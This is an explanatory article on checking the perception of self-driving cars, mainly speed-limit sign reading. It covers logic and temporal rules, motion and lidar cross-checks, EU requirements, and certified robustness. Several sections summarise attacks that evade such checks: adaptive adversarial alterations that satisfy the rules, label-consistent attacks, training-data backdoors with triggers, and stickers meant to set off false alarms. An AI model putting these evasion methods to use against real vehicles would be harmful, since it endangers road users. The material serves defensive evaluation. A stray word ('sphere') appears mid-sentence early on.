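The team wrote the rules by hand and learned their weights from data. Some of the rules turned out to be bad guesses. "An object on a pavement is a pedestrian" received a weight of 0.957, but "An object near a traffic sign is a pedestrian" received 0.00014, which effectively deletes it. The rule most relevant to speed limits, that a red and white object is a traffic sign, received only 0.181.

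Adilova and colleagues then added artificial brightness, fog, frost and snow to images from a driving dataset. As the damage increased, the network's scores fell sphere sharply while the rules' scores hardly changed, and the combination did better than the network alone. The rules' scores were stable partly because the program took object outlines from the correct annotations, which the added effects did not change. Brightness and snow also added white to the images, so the colour rules classified objects as signs with higher confidence. The test set had about 2,000 traffic signs but only 20 pedestrians, so the results for pedestrians are weak evidence.

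Relations could still help with speed limits by showing which road a sign belongs to. In the cases Brussels Signal described, cars braked on the motorway for a 70 sign meant for exiting traffic. A rule could reject such a limit if the scene graph places the sign beside the exit lane and the car is not in that lane. Relations between signs could also reveal errors. Where an authority posts the same limit on both sides of a road, readings of 30 on the left and 80 on the right cannot both be correct. Neither study tested such rules.

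### A rule against flickering limits

A fixed sign shows the same number for the whole time a car approaches it. If the program can follow one sign *s* through the video, a rule can therefore compare readings over time:

$$\text{reads}(s,80) \rightarrow \mathbf{H}_{[1,4]}\,\neg\,\text{reads}(s,30)$$

The operator **H** means "at every moment in this past interval", here from one to four frames ago. Under the rule, a sign that reads 80 now must not have read 30 in any of the last four frames. The sequence 30, 30, 80 breaks the rule at the third frame. Electronic signs need an exemption because they can change while in view. The rule uses only the current and past frames, so a car can evaluate it immediately.

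Signal temporal logic adds a measure of how clearly a rule holds. Suppose the car accepts a reading of 80 only if the network's confidence in it has been at least 60% in each of the last five frames. The confidences are 0.92, 0.88, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.90. Subtracting 0.60 gives the margin for each frame, and "always" takes the smallest:

$$\min(0.32,\ 0.28,\ -0.30,\ 0.25,\ 0.30) = -0.30$$

The margin is negative, so the car does not accept the reading. A rule that required high confidence at least once would use the largest margin, 0.32, and the reading would pass.

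Requiring all five frames is strict. If the network reads each frame correctly 95% of the time and errors are independent, all five are right in only 77% of windows. Requiring four of five raises this to 98%, and an engineer can write that rule as five alternatives joined by "or". The looser rule also lets more errors through. If the network misreads a 30 sign as 80 in 10% of frames, it makes that error in all five frames in one window in 100,000, and in at least four of five in about one in 2,200.

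Real errors are rarely independent from frame to frame. McAfee's tape was on the sign in every frame, so a steady reading of 85 could satisfy either version. Rules about flicker help against brief glare, motion blur and borderline readings, but not against damage to the sign itself.

### Does the object move like its label?

An object's movement over several frames can also reveal that it was misclassified. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a system that compares an object's label with the movement of its bounding box. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, takes the box's position, height and width in each frame and predicts the class without using the image. If its prediction differs from the detector's label, the system raises an alarm.

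On BDD100K, a collection of real driving videos, PercepGuard raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary objects. Five frames were enough for a decision, which the paper translates into 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But the dataset has five frames per second, so the five frames covered most of a second. Objects would move much less in 0.17 seconds, and PercepGuard might do worse as a result.

For the main attack, the team computed patches that made the detector label a car as a person, which could cause the vehicle behind to brake hard. The table gives results for the largest patch. In the last two rows, PercepGuard also received its own vehicle's speed and the object's relative speed.

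| Videos and attacker | Objects mislabelled | Mislabelled objects caught | Attacks that succeed unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, unaware of PercepGuard | 92.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Real, aware of PercepGuard | 87.6% | 85.7% | 12.6% |
| Simulated, aware, controls the camera only | 88.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Simulated, aware, also controls speed sensor and lidar | 90.9% | 72.7% | 24.8% |

An attacker who knows about the check can make the box tall and narrow, like a person's. Speed data make this harder, because a real person does not keep pace with a car at 30 mph. Man and colleagues credit the speed data with the rise from about 86% to 99%. But one figure comes from real videos and the other from a simulator, so the videos may account for some of the difference. In physical tests with a screen or projector, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks.

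A 30 sign and an 80 sign move through the image in the same way, so PercepGuard could not tell them apart. It might, however, stop a car from adopting the number on a round sticker on the back of a lorry as its speed limit. As the car approaches a roadside sign, the sign's box grows and drifts towards the edge of the image, whereas the sticker stays in roughly the same place while the car follows the lorry. The check would need an exception for the vehicle-mounted signs that are valid under German law.

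### Temporal monitors that work from images

Temporal rules about the physical world need quantities that a camera does not measure directly, such as the distance to a pedestrian. If a network estimates these quantities, its errors carry over into the verdict on whether a rule holds. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) allow for these errors by subtracting a safety margin from the estimate of how much the rule holds by. They use conformal prediction to choose the margin from the network's errors on calibration data. If the network estimates that a rule holds by 0.32 and the margin is 0.25, the monitor certifies the rule because the difference, 0.07, is positive. With a margin of 0.40, it would report the result as uncertain.

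Engineers can change the rule without retraining the network, as long as the new rule uses the same components. The paper compares two designs. A rolling monitor estimates the current values in each frame, stores them and applies the rule to the stored history. A semantic-basis monitor directly estimates simple quantities that describe the recent past, such as the smallest clearance in the last 16 steps. The rolling monitor has an easier task, but it must allow for the worst error at any step, so its margin grows with the length of the window.

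In a simulated crossing with pedestrians, the rolling monitor had a margin of 0.21 for a window reaching back one step, compared with 0.33 for the semantic-basis monitor. For a window reaching back 16 steps, the margins were 2.25 and 0.56. At that length, the semantic-basis monitor certified 87.4% of moments as safe, and the rolling monitor certified 60.0%. Every moment was in fact safe under this rule, so both monitors left some safe moments uncertified.

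Those margins give a 90% guarantee for one randomly chosen moment in a new episode, provided new episodes resemble the calibration data. A guarantee that covers every moment of an episode at once is much harder to meet, and under it the semantic-basis monitor certified only 36.5% of moments in the same test. On recorded traffic from Waymo, both designs met their 90% guarantee, but they worked from small bird's-eye drawings of the scene, not a car's camera images.

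Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, avoid naming physical quantities altogether. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The engineer supplies a reference image, and a condition such as "the gripper is holding the object" counts as true when the current embedding is close enough to that of the reference:

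$$\lVert z_t - z_{\text{ref}} \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Temporal operators then combine such conditions into rules. In a simple navigation task, the monitor agreed with the true state more than 96% of the time. Choosing ε by conformal prediction raised the share of true events it detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. On real recordings of robot arms, its average F1 score was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model. The version of Qwen2-VL tested was a small one of an old model, so the gap is weak evidence about current models.

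The method failed to recover the order of events in one of five real recordings, where different phases of the task had similar embeddings. Speed limits would probably cause the same problem. An encoder trained on general images produces almost identical embeddings for two signs that differ by one digit, so an ε loose enough to accept a dirty 30 sign might also accept an 80 sign. Neither monitoring paper tests traffic signs, so an engineer could adapt their methods, but the papers don't show that a sign check would work.

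### Comparing the camera with lidar

A camera measures an object's direction more precisely than its distance. The frustum attack exploits this by shifting an object's lidar points along the camera's line of sight. The false position still lines up with the camera image, so a check that compares boxes one at a time misses the attack. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, calculate that an attacker could move a vehicle by over 40 metres while the two boxes still overlapped by more than 90%.

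One proposed check has two stages. The program first builds a scene graph from each sensor's data and tests each graph against physical and common-sense knowledge, which would reveal a graph that is impossible on its own. It then matches the objects in the camera's graph with those in the lidar's graph and compares the relations between them.

Their detailed example is a simulated street with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck. A general-purpose AI model was prompted to build a scene graph from the camera image. Simple geometric rules produced relations such as "in front of" and "near" from the lidar data. After the attack moved the van in the lidar data, the relation between the van and the truck no longer matched the one from the camera.

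The paper is a proposal with a few worked cases, and it gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. False alarms could easily be a problem, because the AI model has to infer depth from a flat image and each wrong guess could look like an attack. The paper says that a program must decide whether an unmatched relation comes from noise or from tampering, but it leaves the method to future work.

Lidar could help establish where a speed limit sign stands, and so which lane it applies to. The car can check the number on the sign against a map.

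### What the EU requires

Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires new vehicles in the European Union to have intelligent speed assistance. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the requirement has covered all new vehicles sold there since July 2024. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets out the technical details, requires a system to determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance in a road test, and for at least 80% on each of urban, non-urban and motorway roads. The system must also recognise a numerical sign no later than two seconds after the car passes it. A five-frame flicker rule fits well within that time.

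These requirements apply only when the sign is undamaged, uncovered, in clear view for at least a second, and not obscured by fog, heavy rain or snow. A system could therefore meet them and still misread every sign with tape on it. The regulation states that vandalised or manipulated signs can mislead a system, and it leaves the driver responsible for obeying the limit.

Manufacturers may use cameras, maps or both. The preamble describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art. It also states that "real-world explicit numerical speed limit signs, should always take precedence" over other information in the vehicle. A check can still use a map to reject a camera reading, because the precedence belongs to the sign itself. If the camera reads 85 from a 35 sign, rejecting that reading helps the car follow the sign.

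The regulation also lets the car display an assumed limit, with a question mark next to the number, when no limit is available for certain listed reasons. The same display would suit a map value that replaces a rejected reading, if the regulation allowed it there.

The system must remain reliable for 14 years after the car's manufacture. If it depends on a map, the manufacturer must offer updates at least once a year and may charge for them only after the first seven years. Even a driver who installs every update may therefore spend months with a map that lacks a new speed limit.

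The preamble allows a map without speed limits that marks only urban areas and main motorways. Such a map would be enough for many context rules, including a cap on readings in towns. Town boundaries also change much less often than the speed limits on town streets.

### Accuracy by distance and at changes of limit

According to Autocar, the EU road test covers 250 miles, so a car can show the wrong limit for 25 of them and still pass. Thatcham Research accepts that distance is a useful baseline but argues that it may not reflect how a system performs at key moments, such as when the limit changes. Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink* reports that in Thatcham's June 2026 tests of three cars, the worst car showed the right limit for 91% of the distance but at only 74% of the changes. The gap was smaller for the best car, the BMW mentioned earlier.

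The worst car's two figures can both be true. Suppose a 100-kilometre route has 50 changes of limit, and a car gets 13 of them wrong and takes 700 metres to correct itself each time. It handles 74% of the changes correctly but shows the wrong limit for only 9.1 kilometres, so it scores 91% by distance and passes, even though one of those 700-metre stretches may include a school that was the reason for a lower limit.

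*In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* (Hyde, 2026) identifies the MG ZS as the car that was wrong one time in four. That figure matches the worst car's errors at changes of limit, so it should not be read as the share of the journey for which the display was wrong. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, describes the hybrid version of the MG ZS as combining map limits with camera readings. If Thatcham's car used the same system, having both sources was not enough to make it accurate.

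The distance measure also makes some responses to a violation look better than they are. A car that rejects a doubtful reading and keeps its old limit will usually be right by distance, because most of any journey lies between changes of limit. But keeping the old limit is always wrong where the limit changes, so engineers who add a consistency check should also measure its effect there.

### A recognised sign and a different limit on the display

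Another source inside the car can override a correct reading. *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes a July 2026 test by Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety. The group tested the system over three days and about 400 kilometres. The car's screen showed that it had recognised 30 km/h signs at the roadside, but it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h. The car exceeded the limit on most of the tested 30 km/h stretches around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h.

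Despite the headline, the signs on the screen suggest that reading was not the main problem. The system recognised the sign but still displayed 50 as the limit. The report does not establish why. An old map could cause this, as could software that drops a zone's limit too soon. Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions.

The driving speed is weaker evidence than the display. Sweden's transport authority objected to a feature that lets the car exceed posted limits, according to newmobility.news' *La Suède demande à l'UE de rejeter le système FSD de Tesla* (2026). A car with such a feature might drive at 44 even if it had the correct limit.

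Rules about legal values would not have caught the wrong display. According to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*, 30 km/h is the general limit in the city, but some major roads have limits of 50 or 70. A display of 50 is therefore legal in principle. A rule could instead compare the display with the last sign the car recognised:

$$\text{lastSign}(u) \wedge \text{displayed}(v) \wedge \neg\,\text{newRoad} \rightarrow v = u$$

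If the car has recognised a 30 sign, has not since turned onto another road or passed an end sign, and displays 50, the rule is violated. The check needs no extra detector, because the car already has both values. It applies to the final output, after the system chooses between its sources, whereas the checks described so far apply to the inputs.

### A stale map and a new 30 zone

Suppose a city turns a group of 50 km/h streets into a 30 km/h zone, with signs only at the entrances, and a car's map still lists the old limit. The table adds two other situations, in which the map is right and the camera reading is misleading. The last method also rejects any reading above 70 km/h in town and uses the map value instead.

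| | Entrance to the new zone | Inside the new zone | 30 sign misread as 80 | 30 sign for a side street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True limit | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Map | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Camera | 30 | no sign | 80 | 30 |
| Map always wins | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Sign wins while in view | 30 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Sign wins until the next sign | 30 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| Same, with a cap of 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

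If the sign takes precedence only while it is in view, the car recognises the 30 sign and then returns to 50, as in Brussels. Keeping the sign's value until the next sign fixes this, but the car must also drop the value when it leaves the zone, and if it missed the end sign it would stay at 30 for too long. The cap catches the misread 80 but would not have caught a misread 50. Every method that relies on signs still gets the side street wrong, and fixing that requires a rule about which road the sign belongs to.

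A system can also weigh the two sources by how reliable they are. Suppose that 5% of the streets the map lists at 50 have become 30 zones since its release, and that no other limits have changed. The camera reads a 30 sign correctly 95% of the time and misreads a 50 sign as 30 1% of the time. If it reads 30, the odds that the limit is 30 and not 50 are

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.95 \times 0.01} = 5$$

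The limit is therefore 30 with a probability of 83%, and the system should use the camera's reading instead of the map's. If the map is so recent that only 0.1% of the streets have changed, the odds that the limit is 30 fall to about 0.095, and the probability to 9%. The system should then use the map's limit of 50, unless the engineer considers driving at 50 in a 30 zone more than about ten times as bad as driving at 30 on a 50 street. A matching reading from a second sign across the road would multiply the odds by 95 and raise the probability to 90%, if the errors in the two readings were independent.

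These figures are invented, but they show that the system needs to account for the age of its map. It should also use the sign's position. If the map records sign positions and the car detects a sign in a new place, the street has probably changed since the map's release, and the starting figure of 0.1% is much too low for that street.

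## Testing the check against an attacker

An attacker can read the rules a check uses and look for a wrong output that satisfies them, whereas a map goes out of date regardless of the rules that depend on it. Engineers therefore write down a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can change, before testing a check against attacks.

| What the attacker can use | Example | Possible result |
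|---|---|---|
| The image | Tape on a sign | A wrong reading |
| Knowledge of the rules | Aiming for 45 mph instead of 85 on a city street | A wrong reading that breaks no rule |
| Knowledge of the attribute detectors | Stickers that mislead the classifier and the shape detector together | Attributes that match the wrong reading |
| The context | A false satellite position | A town street that the car treats as a motorway |
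| The training data | Mislabelled images that contain a small pattern | A network that gives a chosen reading whenever it sees the pattern |

For traffic signs, engineers should assume that the attacker knows the rules, because the law and the sign catalogue are public. The detectors are harder to obtain, but an attacker can buy the car, or train substitute networks on public images and hope that images that fool the substitutes also fool the originals. Changing the context is harder than putting tape on a sign, because it means interfering with a map or a satellite signal.

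### Attacks that ignore the check

Many alterations can make a classifier mislabel an image, but only some of the resulting outputs break a rule. An attack aimed only at the classifier uses whichever alteration works, so testing with it measures how often a fairly arbitrary error breaks a rule. It does not show whether another alteration could fool the classifier into an output that satisfies every rule. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, searches for such an alteration.

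On real videos, Man and colleagues' movement check caught every patch attack that ignored the check, but only 86% of those designed to evade it. The white-box tests of KEMLP targeted only its main model, so they are the weaker kind of test, in which the attack ignores the check.

### An albatross that becomes an ostrich

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, tested a rule-based check against both kinds of attack. Their networks give each image several labels at once, such as "zebra", "mammal" and "black stripes". The rules are statements in first-order logic, which can say that something holds for every image. One is that anything that flies and lays eggs is a bird:

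$$\text{fly}(x) \wedge \text{layEggs}(x) \rightarrow \text{bird}(x)$$

The program turns each rule into a penalty between 0 and 1. For this rule, the penalty is

$$f_{\text{fly}}\, f_{\text{layEggs}}\,(1 - f_{\text{bird}})$$

where each *f* is the network's score for that label. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give a penalty of about 0.50. The weighted sum of all the penalties is the image's violation score. The team used this score twice, first as an extra loss during training and then as a test on new images. The check rejects an image if its violation score exceeds a threshold, which the team set so that it rejected about 10% of unaltered validation images.

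A network could satisfy every "if-then" rule by reporting no labels. To prevent this, the team added rules that require the network to choose at least one label, and gave the rule about the main classes ten times the usual weight.

The experiments used three collections of photographs:

| Dataset | Labels | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 7 animals and 26 more general labels | Links between animals and their properties |
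| CIFAR-100 | 100 specific classes and 20 broader ones | Which specific class belongs to which broader one |
| PASCAL-Part | 20 objects and 44 parts | Which parts an object can have, and which objects can have a part |

Only 30% of the training images were labeled, and in two of the datasets even those images lacked most of their labels. The rules therefore gave the networks information that the labels did not, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly in most cases.

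The adaptive attack searches for a small alteration that makes the network rank a wrong class above the correct one while keeping the violation score low. An earlier version of the study, *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?* (2020), shows both attacks on one photograph of an albatross. The attack that ignored the rules changed the label to "ostrich", but the violation score rose above the threshold and the check rejected the image. The adaptive attack also changed the label to "ostrich", but the violation score rose at first and then fell below the threshold, so the image passed. In both cases a person could barely see the change.

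The next table gives the results on ANIMALS for a network trained with the rules. The attacker could alter each image by at most 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. With the check on, an attacked image counts as correct if the network labels it correctly or the check rejects it.

| Attack | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
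| None | 99.1% | 93.2% |
| Ignores the rules, designed on a substitute network | 76.7% | 98.3% |
| Ignores the rules, aims for particular wrong classes | 18.0% | 97.3% |
| Ignores the rules, aims for any confident error | 51.1% | 66.6% |
| Adaptive | 31.7% | 60.7% |

The last three attacks had full access to the network. The adaptive attack got nearly four in ten images past the check with a wrong label. A tester who ran only the attack aimed at particular classes would conclude that the check stops nearly everything.

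The attack that aimed for any confident error did almost as much damage without using the rules. Melacci and colleagues explain that it pushed images so far into a wrong class that the other labels came to agree with that class. On a second network, where the team had retrained only the last layer, this attack did more damage than the adaptive attack, leaving 47.8% of images correct or rejected compared with 56.8%. An attack that uses the rules should be stronger, so the adaptive attack was evidently not as strong as it could have been. The team notes that the other attack uses a more advanced search. A better adaptive attack would probably lower the 60.7% figure.

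The scoring also favours the check, because a rejection counts as an error on an unaltered photograph but as a success on an attacked one. As a result, the system was "99.8% accurate" under one attack, higher than its 93.2% on unaltered photographs, and a check that rejected everything would score 100% under every attack.

It is also unclear whether rules are the best basis for rejecting images. The team compared their check with Neural Rejection, which uses no rules and rejects images that look unlike the training data. On a network trained without rules, the two did about equally well against the adaptive attack (39.3% for the rules and 37.3% for Neural Rejection), but Neural Rejection kept 98.6% accuracy on unaltered images and the rule check only 92.7%. The rule check did better than Neural Rejection when the network was trained with the rules. This is somewhat surprising, since training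 a network on a rule can make the rule less useful as a check. That seems to have happened on PASCAL-Part, where the check worked better on networks trained without the rules. The team attributes this to the difficulty of recognising small parts.

On CIFAR-100 the check helped much less, raising the result under the adaptive attack from 31.4% to 37.6%. An attack that produced a wrong specific class often also produced the matching broader class, so the two labels agreed. The same problem could occur with traffic signs if a network that outputs "speed limit" nearly always outputs "round" too.

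The team also varied the rules on ANIMALS. With more rules, the check stopped more of the attacks that ignored the rules, but showed no clear trend against the adaptive attack. Deliberate mistakes in four rules weakened the check without making it useless. The most harmful mistake was loosening a rule's conclusion, for example from "zebra" to "zebra or tiger", which lets a wrong answer satisfy the rule.

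Melacci and colleagues argue that attackers will often not know the rules, and they leave open how hard the rules would be to infer. That assumption may hold for a factory's private rules about its products, but it is a poor one for road signs.

### Attacks that keep the labels consistent

*Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) presents an attack designed to keep a network's labels consistent with each other. Suppose an attacker wants a network to stop reporting a boat. If the network still reports "vehicle" and "craft" but no particular kind of vehicle, a rule can expose the attack. The program therefore uses a graph of how labels relate to find the smallest set that must change together, then looks for an alteration to the input that changes only those labels.

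The experiments tested three networks on two photograph collections, changing each pixel by at most 1% of its range. The table shows how often an attack on one label succeeded and left all the labels consistent.

| Network | PASCAL-VOC, ordinary attack | PASCAL-VOC, consistent attack | NUS-WIDE, ordinary attack | NUS-WIDE, consistent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN | 75.5% | 99.4% | 43.5% | 95.8% |
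| ASL | 52.8% | 98.8% | 50.0% | 96.1% |
| ML-Decoder | 66.2% | 96.2% | 56.4% | 84.9% |

Nearly all the ordinary attacks also changed the intended label, so the two kinds of attack differ in how many a consistency check could have caught. For ML-GCN on NUS-WIDE, a check based on the graph would have caught about 56% of the successful ordinary attacks but only 3% of the successful consistent ones.

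The result counts against checks whose labels all come from one network. It is weaker evidence about separate detectors, because the attacker here had to fool only one network and had full access to it. However, alterations made for one of the three networks often worked on the others, and those from the consistent attack transferred best. Separate networks can therefore share a weakness that an attacker finds by studying only one of them.

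An attacker trying to fool a sign reader would probably target the number, since shape and colour rules cannot detect a 30 misread as an 80. A test that uses only stop signs will therefore overstate the value of those rules.

### Backdoors and reachability

An attacker with access to the training data doesn't need to compute an alteration for each image. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* measured how much rules limit such an attacker. The study used DeepProbLog, a system in which a neural network assigns probabilities to concepts and a logic program derives the answer from them. In the multiplication task, the network classifies one handwritten digit, and the program multiplies it by a second digit supplied as context. The comparison model had the same image network but learned the final step from data instead of following rules.

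The attacker added a trigger to 10% of the training images and changed their answers to a chosen target. The attacker could not change the context, the logic program or the training procedure. The four triggers were a small patch, a slight warping of the image, a faint pattern spread across it and a fake reflection. An attack counted as successful if the model answered correctly without the trigger and gave the target answer with it.

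Whether the rules help depends on how often they permit the target. The study calls this reachability:

$$R(t) = \max_{z}\; \Pr_{c}\,\bigl[K(z,c) = t\bigr]$$

Here *t* is the target, *z* is the concept that the trigger makes the network report, *c* is the context, and *K*(*z*, *c*) is the answer that the program derives from *z* and *c*. The attacker picks the *z* that leads to the target in the largest share of contexts, and the formula gives that share.

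In multiplication, the target 0 has a reachability of 1, because a digit read as 0 gives a product of 0 whatever the other digit is. The target 24 has a reachability of about 0.1. If the trigger makes the network read a 6, the product is 24 only when the other digit is a 4, which happens one time in ten. The target 13 has a reachability of 0, since no two digits multiply to 13.

The table shows how often the patch trigger produced the target. In the clothing task, two items must suit the same season and belong on different parts of the body. In the driving task, the program derives actions from 21 reported facts about the scene.

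| Task and target | Reachability | Plain network | Rule-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0 | 1.00 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication, 24 | 0.10 | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0 | 59.9% | 0% |
| Clothing, bag | 0.81 | 99.9% | 81.6% |
| Clothing, ankle boot | 0.57 | 99.9% | 56.7% |
| Driving, go forward | 1 | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Driving, go forward and stop | 0 | 99.7% | 0% |

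Reachability predicted the rule-based model's results almost exactly. For bags and trousers, which the rules allow with most other items, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time with three of the four triggers. The fourth trigger, the faint pattern, worked only 56% of the time for bags and 43% for trousers, and it failed against both models in the arithmetic tasks.

The formula assumes that the trigger always produces the same concept. An attacker who could see the context and choose among several triggers would succeed more often. For the target 24, having one trigger for each useful digit would let the attack work in the contexts 3, 4, 6 and 8, which is 40% of cases instead of 10%. The study didn't test this attack.

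A reachability of 0 also means only that the model never gives the attacker's chosen answer. The trigger may still cause a different wrong answer. A second set of tests counted any wrong answer as a successful attack. With the patch trigger, these attacks succeeded 92.6% of the time on the rule-based model for addition, compared with 98.4% on the plain network. For driving, they succeeded slightly more often on the rule-based model, at 95.7% compared with 94.6%. The clothing rules reduced success the most, from 99.7% to 78.3%.

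Multiplication was an exception. Attacks with the warping trigger succeeded 83.3% of the time on the plain network and 0.6% on the rule-based model. With the reflection trigger, they succeeded 91.2% and 12.7% of the time. The study attributes this to the large number of possible answers, which made it harder to learn a mapping that satisfied the rules. The attacker's choice of labels probably explains much of it. Each poisoned image was labelled with the next answer up, so the label for an image of a 3 with the context 8 changed from 24 to 25. No digit times 8 is 25, so the rule-based model could not learn the change. In the addition task, by contrast, reading the digit in the image as one higher gives the next answer nearly every time. An attacker who knew the multiplication rule could have chosen products that fit the context, so this result is weak evidence that the rules protect the model.

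### Reachability on the road

For a speed limit sign, the concept is the number that the network reports, and the context is the class of road. Suppose 60% of a car's driving is urban, 30% rural and 10% on motorways, with signs spread evenly, and the rules allow a limit of 80 only on the last two. The reachability of 80 is then

$$R(80) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$$

A trigger that always produces an 80 would succeed on at most 40% of signs. A limit that the rules allow everywhere has a reachability of 1, so the check can't stop a trigger that produces it. A limit of 30 might be one, since any road can have a low limit during roadworks.

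The definition includes only signs that the network reads correctly without the trigger and that do not already show the target. If 10 of every 100 signs are rural signs that show 80, 90 remain. Of these, 30 stand where an 80 is allowed, so the reachability falls to 30/90, or about 0.33.

These averages apply to an attacker who cannot choose the place, such as one who hides a trigger in the training data and waits for it to turn up. An attacker who puts tape on a sign can choose the road. The reachability of 80 is 0 at a sign in town and 1 at a sign on a rural road, whatever the average is. An engineer should therefore list reachability by road class and consider the harm in each. These rules block a false reading of 80 outside a school, which would be much worse than the same reading on a road with a limit of 70.

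An attacker who controls the context can get a false speed limit past the check. For example, a false satellite position could make the car treat a town street as a motorway, where the rules allow a limit of 80. Using two independent sources for the road class, such as the map and the buildings that the camera sees, would make this attack harder.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

Some attackers may want to trigger the check. If a car slows down or hands control to the driver when the check finds a violation, anyone who can cause violations can make the car do this.

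The animal experiments suggest that an attacker can easily cause rejections. One attack that ignored the rules left 29.5% of images with the right label. With the check on, 99.8% were either right or rejected, so the check must have rejected at least 70% of the attacked images. The results table counts all these rejections as successes for the defence, but an attacker who wanted rejections would have succeeded.

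Adding detectors makes it harder for an attacker to hide a misreading but easier to cause a false alarm, because misleading one detector is enough to trigger an alarm. Suppose an attack misleads each detector independently with a probability of 0.3, in the way the attacker needs.

| Detectors | Chance of hiding a misreading | Chance of triggering an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 51% |
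| 5 | 0.2% | 83% |

The second column assumes that the classifier has already misread the sign. The true gap is probably wider, because any wrong attribute can set off the alarm, but only particular wrong attributes can hide a misreading.

How much an attacker gains by triggering the check depends on how the car responds. Anyone can already cover or remove a sign, and the car then drives as if the sign were not there. If the car also ignores a sign that the check rejects, a sticker that triggers the alarm achieves no more than covering the sign, although it may go unnoticed for longer. If the car instead brakes hard on a motorway, an attacker can use the sticker to cause a collision. An engineer could let the car slow gently and prompt the driver when the check rejects a sign, but reserve hard braking for cases with other evidence of danger.

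Tests should report rejected images separately from correctly read ones, both with and without attacks. Otherwise, a system whose check an attacker can set off at will looks the same as one that reads every sign correctly. Cars could also report the location of each alarm, because repeated alarms at one sign suggest damage, tampering or a map error.

### Proving that no small alteration works

Testing against particular attacks leaves open whether a better attack exists. A certificate rules one out for alterations up to a certain size, even if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its rules and detectors.

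The usual method for large networks is randomised smoothing. A program adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer. A small alteration can shift the proportions of the answers only so far, so a clear winner must remain the winner. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, give the size of alteration that the answer is sure to survive:

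$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

σ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability of the winning answer and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a distance along a standard bell curve. With σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the formula gives about 0.32.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, extends this to a system with rules. Smoothing first gives a range for each detector's probability *p* under any alteration of size up to *C*. The lower end of the range is

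$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{C}{\sigma}\right)$$

If a detector gives 0.95 to "octagon", and both *C* and σ are 0.25, no permitted alteration can lower that score below 0.74. A second program then looks for the worst result the rules could produce from any combination of values within the ranges.

In the paper's example, a stop-sign detector alone guarantees a probability of at least 0.3, which is too low for a certificate. Detectors for the octagon and the word STOP each guarantee at least 0.9. When the program combines all three through the rules, the guaranteed probability of a stop sign rises to at least 0.7, which is high enough to certify the answer.

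### Why certifying the rules is as hard as counting

The second step is difficult because a Markov logic network sums over every combination of facts, and 25 yes-or-no facts already give about 34 million combinations. This problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. No known method is fast in every case.

One might hope to certify the answer without computing its probability. The paper proves that this is no easier. Let $Z_1$ be the total weight of the combinations in which the answer is "yes" and $Z_0$ the total for "no". Add an adjustable weight β to "yes", so that its probability becomes

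$$\frac{e^{\beta} Z_1}{Z_0 + e^{\beta} Z_1}$$

A small change in β moves this probability most when the probability is one half, which happens when $e^{\beta} = Z_0/Z_1$. If a fast program could test whether a small change in β moves the probability by more than a given amount, we could run it repeatedly to find the most sensitive value of β. For example, if that value were ln 4, then $Z_0$ would be four times $Z_1$, and the original probability of "yes" would be 0.2. A fast robustness test would therefore also be a fast way to compute the original probability, which is the counting problem.

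The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the two totals can be computed, which is realistic for small sets of rules. They then bound each total separately, which gives a valid guarantee that may be more cautious than necessary.

They tested the method on 12 types of German road sign, using 13 attribute detectors. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test signs that the system provably labels correctly under every alteration up to the given size. Each figure is the best result from three noise strengths.

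| Largest alteration | Smoothed network alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| 1.00 | 61.7% | 62.5% |

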